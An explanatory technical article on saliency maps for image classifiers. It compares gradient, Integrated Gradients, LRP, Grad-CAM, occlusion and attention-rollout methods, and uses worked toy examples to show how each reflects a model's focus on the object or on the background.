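# Saliency maps as evidence of what an image classifier uses: object focus and background focus

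## What a saliency map shows, and what "attends to" can mean

A saliency map is a picture, usually laid over a photograph, that marks the parts of the photograph that matter to a model's output. The model is typically an image classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "boat", "car" or "husky". If the bright part of the map lies on the boat, people tend to say that the model "attends to" the boat. If it lies on the water, they say that the model relies on the background. Researchers also compare models this way and prefer the one whose maps fall more on the object. Whether that preference is justified depends on what the map measures, and "attends to" can mean several things.

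### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 4 for "boat", 2 for "car" and 1 for "bird" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

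The probability of a class can change even when its logit does not. If the "car" logit in this example falls from 2 to 0, the probability of "boat" rises to about 0.94, although the "boat" logit is unchanged. A saliency map of the probability may therefore mark pixels that affect only another class's logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using the logit to generate images typical of a class, and it also computes its saliency maps from the logit.

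Two classifier designs recur in this literature. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, keeps the positive responses, often merges neighbouring responses into one, and repeats this over several layers until the last layers combine the results into class scores. A vision transformer, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. The model adds one more, the class token, which starts with no image content, gathers information from the others layer by layer, and is used to compute the final class scores.

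Developers train both designs on labelled photographs, adjusting the model's weights until its answers match the labels. The label "boat" applies to the whole photograph and does not show which parts are boat and which are water.

The adjustment relies on gradients, and so do many saliency maps. The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a more intense pixel would raise the logit if the slope is positive, and a dimmer one would raise it if the slope is negative.

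### One image, one class

A saliency map proper is an array with one number per pixel or region, meant to give the importance of that place to a classifier's output on one image. Each map is also specific to one class. Simonyan and colleagues rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on a given class's score, so a photograph of a dog with a ball has one map for the dog's breed and another for "tennis ball", both from the same network. A pixel's importance may also depend on which alternative the class is compared with. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and point out that fur texture may matter for telling the two breeds apart but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. They see no consensus in the field on what saliency maps are for.

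Comparing a map with the object requires an object mask, which is the set of pixels labelled as the object. All other pixels are background. Object focus is the degree to which a map concentrates on the mask, and background focus is the degree to which it concentrates on the background. Both are properties of a map, while background reliance is a property of the model. It is the amount by which the model's output or accuracy changes when someone changes the background. Most of the difficulty in this subject is in inferring background reliance from object focus.

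Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a picture of where people look, which they record with eye trackers or try to predict. A red buoy may draw every viewer's eye but have no effect on a classifier's boat score.

The other kind comes from inside the vision transformer, where "attention" is a technical term. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights are called attention weights. The network computes them from the similarity between a "query" vector for one token and a "key" vector for another. An attention map displays the weights between the class token and the image patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) take these weights from the last layer and average them over its parallel attention units, or heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed pictures derived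 from attention weights and wrote that their model "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification".

The attention weights alone do not show what the model used as evidence for a class, though that sentence is easily read as saying so. For a given image, the weights are the same for every class. Their effect also depends on the content of the tokens they multiply, and by the last layer a token may hold information from anywhere in the image.

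*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of this. The attention maps of several large models had sharp peaks, often on uniform background. In one version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 2.37% of the patch tokens had vectors of abnormal length. The researchers trained linear models to predict a patch's position in the image from its token alone, and these were right 22.8% of the time for abnormal tokens and 41.7% for ordinary ones. On a benchmark of aircraft types, linear models given a single token reached 79.1% accuracy with abnormal tokens and 17.1% with ordinary ones. The researchers think the network discards the local content of dull patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few spare tokens, called registers, the peaks disappeared.

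Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed much of this, with corrections. In a smaller version of DINOv2, they saw attention peaks on tokens of ordinary length, so a peak alone doesn't prove that a token is used for storage. In a picture of a boat, an attention peak in blank sky may still carry information about the boat.

### Three claims in one phrase

Take a photograph of a boat on open water that a classifier labels "boat". The statement that the model attends to the boat could mean any of the following:

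- Sensitivity: a small change to the boat's pixels would change the score.
- Contribution: the boat's pixels supplied part of the score that this photograph received.
- Necessity: without the boat, the model would no longer answer "boat".

A gradient map measures sensitivity, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes as the difference a tiny change in each pixel would make to the class score. The paper calls the map's match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) say that such a map shows what makes an image more or less a car, which is different from what makes it a car.

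The difference can make a map highlight the background. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph of a rooster with yellow flowers in front of part of the bird. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence for a rooster, because changing those pixels could restore the hidden parts of the bird and raise the rooster score. A mooring post in front of the boat's hull would have the same effect, so the map would show background focus even if the classifier used only the boat.

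*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the task as determining how much each input feature contributed to a chosen output. Each feature's share is measured from a starting point, usually a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image. The simplest such method that Montavon and colleagues present multiplies a pixel's slope by its value. Oddly, a pure black stretch of hull then contributes nothing, however steep the slope, because its value is zero.

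Whether the boat is necessary for the classification depends on what the classifier outputs when the boat is missing from the image. No slope at the original photograph can settle this, because removing the boat is a large change that affects all of the boat's pixels at once.

The separation is exact in a toy classifier that answers "boat" if its boat score is above 0.5. Its inputs are b for the boat and w for the water, each 1 if present, 0 if absent, and in between if faint. The table applies four invented scoring rules to a picture with both boat and water. The first rule has the same form as an example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). The contribution is the boat's Shapley value, which is the average rise in score from adding the boat before the water and after it, starting from a baseline picture with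 neither.

| Rule for the boat score | Slope for the boat | Boat's contribution | Score without the boat | Score without the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller of 1 and b + w | 0 | 0.5 | 1, still "boat" | 1, still "boat" |
| 0.3b + 0.7w | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7, still "boat" | 0.3, fails |
| the smaller of 1 and 2b | 0 | 1 | 0, fails | 1, still "boat" |
| b × w | 1 | 0.5 | 0, fails | 0, fails |

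Under the rule with b + w, either the boat or the water is enough for a score of 1. When both are present, the gradient is zero and covering the boat doesn't change the score, even though the two together raised it from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation, and argue that it shows how gradients and covering single inputs can both miss real contributions. Under the weighted sum, the score is sensitive to the boat and the boat contributes to it, but the classifier would also answer "boat" for an empty sea. Under the rule with 2b, the classifier uses only the boat, yet a gradient map would be blank.

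The product b × w matters most for comparisons between models. The classifier passes every test of attending to the boat, because it is sensitive to the boat, the boat contributes to the answer, and the answer fails without the boat. But it would still miss a boat in dry dock, where there is no water, so evidence that a model needs the object does not show that it can do without the background.

### Object or surroundings

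Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a classifier identifies the location of the object or just uses the surrounding context. They trained a network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They then slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class for each position of the square.

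Zeiler and Fergus printed three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with people and a dog, one of the network's strongest internal responses was to the faces, but the class score depended on the dog. They concluded that the model was localising the objects.

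For these photographs, the result is good evidence that the network needed part of the object. It is weaker evidence about context because, as the product rule shows, a score can fall when the object disappears and still depend on what surrounds it. A small square also hides a dog's face better than a lawn or a sea, since most of the background stays in view wherever the square goes. In the same work, Zeiler and Fergus found a sign of background focus, an internal feature that responded to the grass behind the objects in several photographs, but they did not trace whether that response affected any class score.

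A month later, Simonyan and colleagues wrote that the pixels with the largest gradients could be expected to match the object's location, an expectation the field has kept. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. Their error rate of 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, was respectable for a network trained without boxes. But this use treats the object's position as the correct answer for the map. If a network recognised boats by the water, an accurate map of its evidence would highlight the water instead of the boat and score badly.

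Such networks are possible because surroundings are informative. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes a network that learns, with some success, to predict the class of a blanked-out object from its neighbourhood alone. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as water for "boat". Test photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the shortcut works on them too, and test accuracy does not reveal it. Samek and colleagues cite cases of models with the same accuracy that relied on largely different features. High accuracy does not rule out reliance on the background either. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) includes examples in which noise in the background hurt highly accurate models more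 than noise on the object.

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 demonstration by Google's PAIR research group, compares two classifiers that tell cats from dogs about equally well on 50 test images. On a different set of images, one of them answers "dog" almost every time. It had learned to identify cats by a watermark in the corner, which appeared on every cat photograph in both its training data and the 50 test images. In this case a saliency map helps, because for many images it highlights the corner.

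Google PAIR also built a classifier that relied on the animal's colour, a poor cue. Its saliency maps highlighted the animal's face and body, as a person would expect. Object focus therefore cannot distinguish this classifier from one that recognises the animal's shape.

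## Making a saliency map

The same classifier and the same photograph of a boat can yield saliency maps with very different object focus, depending on the method and its settings. Most methods start from the class score and work back through the network to the image. Others use values from the network's inner layers, or alter the image and measure how the score changes.

In the formulas, S is the logit of the chosen class and xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the photograph. A forward pass is one run of the network from image to scores. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and computes the slope of S with respect to every xᵢ at once. The number of passes roughly indicates how much computation a map takes.

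### Slopes at the photograph

The plain gradient map gives each pixel the steepest of its three colour slopes, without the sign:

pixel's value = the largest of |∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green| and |∂S/∂blue|

Simonyan and colleagues derived the map by treating the network as a linear function near the photograph, with the slopes as its weights. A value of 0.02 means that changing that colour by one unit would move the logit by about 0.02, as long as the slope stays the same. Making the map takes one forward and one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues made ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them.

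The scale of the pixel values matters when comparing models. Slopes for pixel values that run from 0 to 1 are 255 times as large as slopes for values that run from 0 to 255, so the raw values in two models' maps may differ simply because their developers scaled the input differently.

Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, takes the same amount of computation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting that input to zero. It is in units of the logit, and a positive sign means that the input's value counts in favour of the class. Many developers first subtract the average colour from every image, so zero stands for that colour instead of black. Pixels of the average colour, which may include a grey sea, can then never show up in the map. *SmoothGrad* notes that multiplying by the input can also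 turn a sharp edge in the photograph into an edge in the map, even if the gradient has none.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass at each ReLU. A ReLU is the step in which a convolutional network keeps a positive response and turns a negative one into zero. The true gradient passes through a ReLU if the number that went into it was positive. The deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus ignores that number and lets the backward signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, as four invented cases show:

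| Number that went into the ReLU | Signal coming back | True gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but their values are not slopes of the score, so a pixel's number has no exact meaning. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used it to make maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from one photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly the same. The method also fails tests that randomise the network's weights.

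SmoothGrad deals with the speckle in gradient maps by averaging. It adds random noise to the photograph n times, computes a gradient map each time and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × the sum of ∂S/∂x at x + noise

The reason is that slopes can change sharply between images that look identical. The researchers changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a person to notice, and one pixel's slopes varied widely although the classification stayed correct. The average slope over many nearly identical images should therefore be more meaningful than the slope for one image. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples, which require 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

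Noise of that size pushes many pixels out of the valid range. Half of the noisy copies of a pure white sail are brighter than white, so the network receives pixel values that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, and puts the share at up to 12.62% in one experiment.

SmoothGrad's inventors based their case for it on visual inspection. They inspected 200 images for "visual coherence", giving as an example a map that highlights only the object and not the background. They also conceded that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does. Anyone who picks SmoothGrad because its maps look cleaner has therefore favoured object focus before comparing any models.

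### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this goes wrong in a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 1, so f is 0. As x increases, f rises by the same amount until both reach 1, and then f stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so f is 1 and the plain gradient is 0. Gradient times input is also 0 (2 × 0), even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad doesn't help either, because with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, which is 10% of the range from 0 to 2, a sample would have to land five standard deviations below the input to reach the sloped part of the function.

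Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slopes along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

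In practice, a program adds up slopes at a finite number of steps. With five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the five slopes are 1, so the answer is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. The user can detect such a shortfall without knowing the right answer, because the values of all pixels must add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass.

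Completeness means that each number is the pixel's share of the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. But methods that satisfy completeness can divide the difference in different ways. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 at the baseline to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the input that reaches 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective". They argue for Integrated Gradients partly because Shapley values take more computation. For an image with 10,000 inputs, adding the inputs in just one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over takes 10,000 runs of the network.

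### What the baseline does to a map

The choice of baseline can decide whether the background appears in a map at all. In the one-input network, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the attribution from 1 to 0, because the output is already 1 at the new baseline. An invented linear classifier shows the effect on a picture with three pixels: a black hull (0), a white sail (1) and mid-grey water (0.5). The boat score is 2 × sail − 2 × hull + 1 × water. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its weight times its value minus the baseline value, or weight × (value − baseline).

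| Baseline | Hull | Sail | Water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| White (1) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Every row uses the same classifier, and brighter water always raises its boat score. But the water's attribution is positive with a black baseline, negative with a white one, and zero with a grey one, so someone who used the grey baseline would report perfect object focus.

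Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline has a similar effect. Blurring hardly changes a uniform stretch of water, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero there and the water nearly vanishes from the map, even if the network relies on its colour. A blurred baseline is therefore a poor choice for detecting reliance on smooth backgrounds.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For object recognition, they suggest a black image or an image of pure noise, and say black may give cleaner edges. A score near zero is not enough by itself, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and traces of the microscope would then appear in the map. Since black and noise are equally valid baselines, it is safer to compare models using maps from both, with the same baselines for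 every model.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide up the score without going through a series of images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

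Rᵢ = the sum over j of zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j, and zⱼ is the total that unit j received. The small constant ε takes the sign of zⱼ and prevents division by nearly zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 4 received 6 from one input and −2 from another. With ε = 0, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2, which add up to 4. With ε = 1, they get 4.8 and −1.6, and 0.8 of the relevance is lost.

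Apart from such losses, the relevances in every layer add up to the class score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. A pixel's number is thus its share of the score, and a negative number is evidence against the class. Making the map takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. There are several rules for dividing relevance, and people mix them, so a description of an LRP map is incomplete unless it states which rules were used. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the ε rule with ε = 1 for the classification layer and another rule, which handles positive and negative inputs separately, for the convolutional layers.

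Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the ε rule becomes equivalent to gradient times input as ε goes to zero, provided that the network is built from ReLUs and similar piecewise linear steps and the totals include the constant that each unit adds (its bias). The intermediate totals cancel from one layer to the next and leave only the product of the weights, which is the gradient.

Both *SmoothGrad* and Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that address saturation. But this version of LRP gives x nothing in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant and the ReLU supplies 0. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduce, avoids the problem by passing back differences from a reference input instead of raw totals. With a reference of 0, it gives x the full change of 1 in the output.

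Sundararajan and colleagues object to both LRP and DeepLIFT because the values these methods assign can depend on how the network is built. They constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, and both methods assigned different values to the inputs of each network. Integrated Gradients assigned the same values in both. When comparing two architectures, some of the difference between their LRP maps could therefore come from how the networks are built and not from what they use.

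### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

In the last convolutional layer, the network holds several hundred feature maps or more. Each is a coarse grid that shows how strongly one learned feature responds in each part of the image. Class activation mapping, or CAM, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, adds these grids together. It requires a network that sums or averages each feature map into one number Fₖ and computes the logit as the sum of wₖ × Fₖ. The same weights then give the map:

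CAM at a cell = the sum over k of wₖ × (feature map k at that cell)

The cells of the map add up to the logit, excluding its constant term, and making the map takes one forward pass. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of the networks they studied and train the networks further, which raised the error of one, VGGnet, from 31.2% to 33.4%. A map from such a network describes the altered model, not the original. The popular ResNet family already has the required final layers, so it needs no changes.

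Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction with Grad-CAM. In place of the weight wₖ, they use αₖ, the average slope of the logit over all the cells of feature map k:

Grad-CAM at a cell = ReLU(the sum over k of αₖ × feature map k at that cell)

An example with two 2-by-2 feature maps shows the steps. The first map responds to hulls and the second to waves.

| Cell | Hull feature | Slope for it | Wave feature | Slope for it |
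|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.2 |

The hull slopes average 0.5 and the wave slopes −0.2. The weighted sums are:

- top left: 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.5
- top right: 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3
- bottom left: 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4
- bottom right: 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.8

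The ReLU turns the two negative sums into zero. The usual last step before display is to divide by the largest value, which gives 1 and 0.2 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. The waves then seem not to matter, although they lower the boat score in this network. The division also gives every map a maximum of 1, so the brightest part of a map looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak.

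If the network ends the way CAM requires, all the cells of a feature map have the same slope, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except for a constant factor and the ReLU. In other networks, averaging the slopes is an approximation that can mark the wrong places. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification and that its support is empirical.

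Much of that empirical support came from tests of locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of their maps and counted how often the boxes missed the labelled object. Removing the ReLU raised this error from 59.65% to 74.98%. They justify the ReLU by saying that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. That is a good reason to use it for locating objects, but the ReLU also removes evidence against the class from the map, wherever in the image it lies.

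### Changing the image

Occlusion, the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, needs no access to the inside of the network. The usual map shows the drop in score:

value at a position = S(photograph) − S(photograph with the square there)

The value is positive if hiding the region lowers the score and negative if hiding it raises the score. In the saturation example, replacing the input of 2 with 0 gives a value of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, while replacing it with 1 gives 0. The colour of the square is therefore also a baseline. Bau calls the choice of mask arbitrary, since one could instead blur the region or cover a circle.

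The size of the square sets the map's resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Moving a 35-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image takes 576 forward passes, and moving it one pixel at a time with padding at the edges takes 50,176. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave a similar map for their cat and dog with far less computation.

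LIME, which Bau also describes, is another method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It trains a linear model to imitate the network on altered versions of one image and displays the linear model's weights. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the network's output may barely change across the altered versions, in which case LIME would miss a saturated input, as the gradient does.

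A recent line of work searches for the best mask instead of trying squares. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to keep the network's output as it was. Their method, SEAMS, gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. Pixels with the value 1 stay visible, and the program replaces the others with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

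(output for the altered image − output for the original)² + a penalty on the visible area

This takes 2,000 rounds of adjustment per image, each with forward and backward passes. The number at a pixel indicates whether the pixel belongs to a set that is enough to preserve the output, and is not a slope or a share of the score. If a boat's hull and its sail would each be enough, the penalty favors keeping only one of them, so the absence of the other doesn't mean the network ignores it. Water can also disappear from the mask because a blurred sea preserves the output as well as a sharp one.

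SEAMS also makes the choice of output explicit. Trędowicz and colleagues got different masks from the same model and photograph depending on whether they preserved the class probability, the final vector of the class token, or the vectors of all the patches.

### Maps for vision transformers

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and occlusion work on vision transformers as they do on convolutional networks. Two other methods use the attention weights. One of them, attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tracks these weights through all the layers, because the tokens in the last layer already mix information from other patches.

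The attention weights of a layer form a matrix A with one row per token. Rollout averages A over the heads. It then allows for the skip connections, through which each token also carries its own content forward unchanged. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual form, in which attention and the token's own content each count for half:

Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I, and rollout = Â(last layer) × … × Â(first layer)

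I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping all of its own content. The saliency map is the class token's row of the product.

An invented transformer with two layers and three tokens shows why this can differ from an ordinary attention map. In the last layer, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to the boat patch and 0.8 to the water patch, so an attention map would show background focus. Halving these weights leaves 0.1 for the boat and 0.4 for the water, and the class token keeps 0.5 of its own content. Suppose that after the first layer the three tokens had these mixtures:

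| Token after the first layer | From the class token | From the boat patch | From the water patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Boat patch | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Water patch | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The boat's value in the rollout is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.385, and the water's value is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.315. The boat now has the higher value because the water token already contained a good deal of information from the boat.

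Rollout needs one forward pass and some matrix products. Its numbers are the shares of attention traced back to each patch, and they are the same for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats them as describing how attention spreads information, not what happens to the tokens' content. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) adds that rollout leaves out the nonlinear processing between the attention steps and in the final classifier. A rollout map can therefore support a claim about where the information in the class token came from, but not about the evidence for "boat".

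Gradient-weighted relevance brings the class back in. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed it in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). They pass relevance back from the chosen class by LRP until every attention weight has a relevance R, and also compute the slope of the class score for every attention weight, ∇A. For each layer they form

I + the average over heads of the positive part of (∇A × R)

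and multiply the layers together as in rollout. An attention weight with a relevance of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 enters as 0.1, while one with a slope of −0.5 enters as 0. A high value for a patch means that information from it reached the class token through attention that raised this class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that the method did better than attention alone on image and text classifiers, and names its dependence on the model's internals as the main limitation.

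Later variants change the weighting. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the attention heads in a rollout, where heads otherwise count equally. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* either keeps the negative gradients that earlier methods discarded or takes absolute values, which reduces the classifier's influence and shows the attention behaviour itself. The absolute version is a poor choice for finding evidence for one class.

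LRP has also become easier to run on transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a newer form that covers attention and normalisation layers. It amounts to gradient times input with altered slopes, and needs only a single backward pass. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, so users don't have to write new rules for each architecture. This removes a practical obstacle to using one method on both a convolutional network and a transformer, but it doesn't answer the objection that LRP depends on how the network is wired.

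### Choosing the settings

**Which output to explain.** A logit map includes everything that raises the class's own score, even if it raises every other score as well. The log-probability takes the other classes into account. Its slope for a pixel is

the sum over classes j of pⱼ × (∂S/∂xᵢ − ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ)

which is an average of the differences between the chosen class and each alternative, weighted by the probability pⱼ of the alternative. Take the logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "boat", "car" and "bird". If brightening a water pixel raises all three logits at a rate of 0.5, the pixel gets 0.5 in a logit map and 0 in a log-probability map. A hull pixel with slopes of 0.5 for "boat", 0.3 for "car" and −0.2 for "bird" also gets 0.5 in the logit map, but about 0.05 in the log-probability map and 0.2 in a map of the boat logit minus the car logit.

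The logit map would show the water and the hull as equally important, although the water pixel cannot change any probability. The log-probability or a difference of logits is therefore better for explaining why the classifier chose "boat". A difference is clearest if there is one obvious rival class. For a general comparison over many photographs, the log-probability doesn't require picking a rival, but where the model is confident, the log-probability's slopes are tiny, and the most likely rivals largely determine the pattern.

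The plain probability is the weakest option for maps that show how much each input contributes. Shrikumar and colleagues show that when either of two inputs is enough for a confident answer, their shares shrink because the probability cannot exceed 1. They recommend using the logit instead, after subtracting the average over all classes from the weights that lead to it.

**Sign or absolute value.** *SmoothGrad* notes that the sign of a plain slope depends on the scene, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give opposite signs. Absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet for this reason, and they lose little when the map only needs to show where the network is sensitive. With Integrated Gradients, LRP or occlusion, the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, and absolute values mix the two. In a map for a network that grades eye disease,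 Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edge of lesions and negative ones inside, so a map of absolute values would mark the whole lesion.

The saliency map also depends on how the values for a pixel's three colours are combined. Contributions of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 add up to 0.1, but the largest absolute value is 0.5. Summing suits contributions because it keeps the total equal to the change in score, while taking the largest absolute value suits slopes.

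Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids but simpler features, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were progressively worse at locating objects. The last convolutional layer is therefore the usual choice, though its grid may be too coarse for small or thin objects. The researchers suspected that the 14-by-14 grid was why their maps missed bicycles.

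**How to enlarge the grid.** On a 224-pixel image, a 7-by-7 map has cells of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 14-by-14 map has cells of 16 by 16. Copying each value across its cell keeps the coarse squares visible. Bilinear interpolation, which Selvaraju and colleagues use, blends neighbouring values into a smooth picture, but it adds no information and moves some of the map across object borders. Suppose a boat exactly fills one cell that is not at the edge of the image, and only that cell has a nonzero value. After copying, 100% of the map lies on the boat. After bilinear interpolation, about 56% does, because three quarters of the total stays inside the cell in each direction and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If two models have grids of different sizes, interpolation will move different amounts of their maps off the object. Averaging the finer map down to a common coarse grid before comparing them avoids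 giving the finer one a false advantage.

A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map can look almost black when displayed. *SmoothGrad* recommends capping values at the 99th percentile. If the outliers lie on the object, capping also lowers the object's share of the map, so anyone who calculates a score from the map should state whether they capped the values first.

### The methods side by side

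The table lists the passes for one class on one photograph. A transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid.

| Method | Resolution | Sign | Access needed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | Signed, usually shown as absolute values | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | Signed | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
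| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | Signed, but without negative signals at each ReLU | Gradients and an altered ReLU | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Signed or absolute | Gradients | About 50 of each |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Signed | Gradients | 20 to 300 of each |
| LRP | Pixel | Signed, depending on the rule | All layers | 1 forward, 1 modified backward |
| CAM | Grid of the last convolutional layer, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 | Signed | Feature maps and final weights, in a network with the right ending | 1 forward |
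| Grad-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer | Positive only | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
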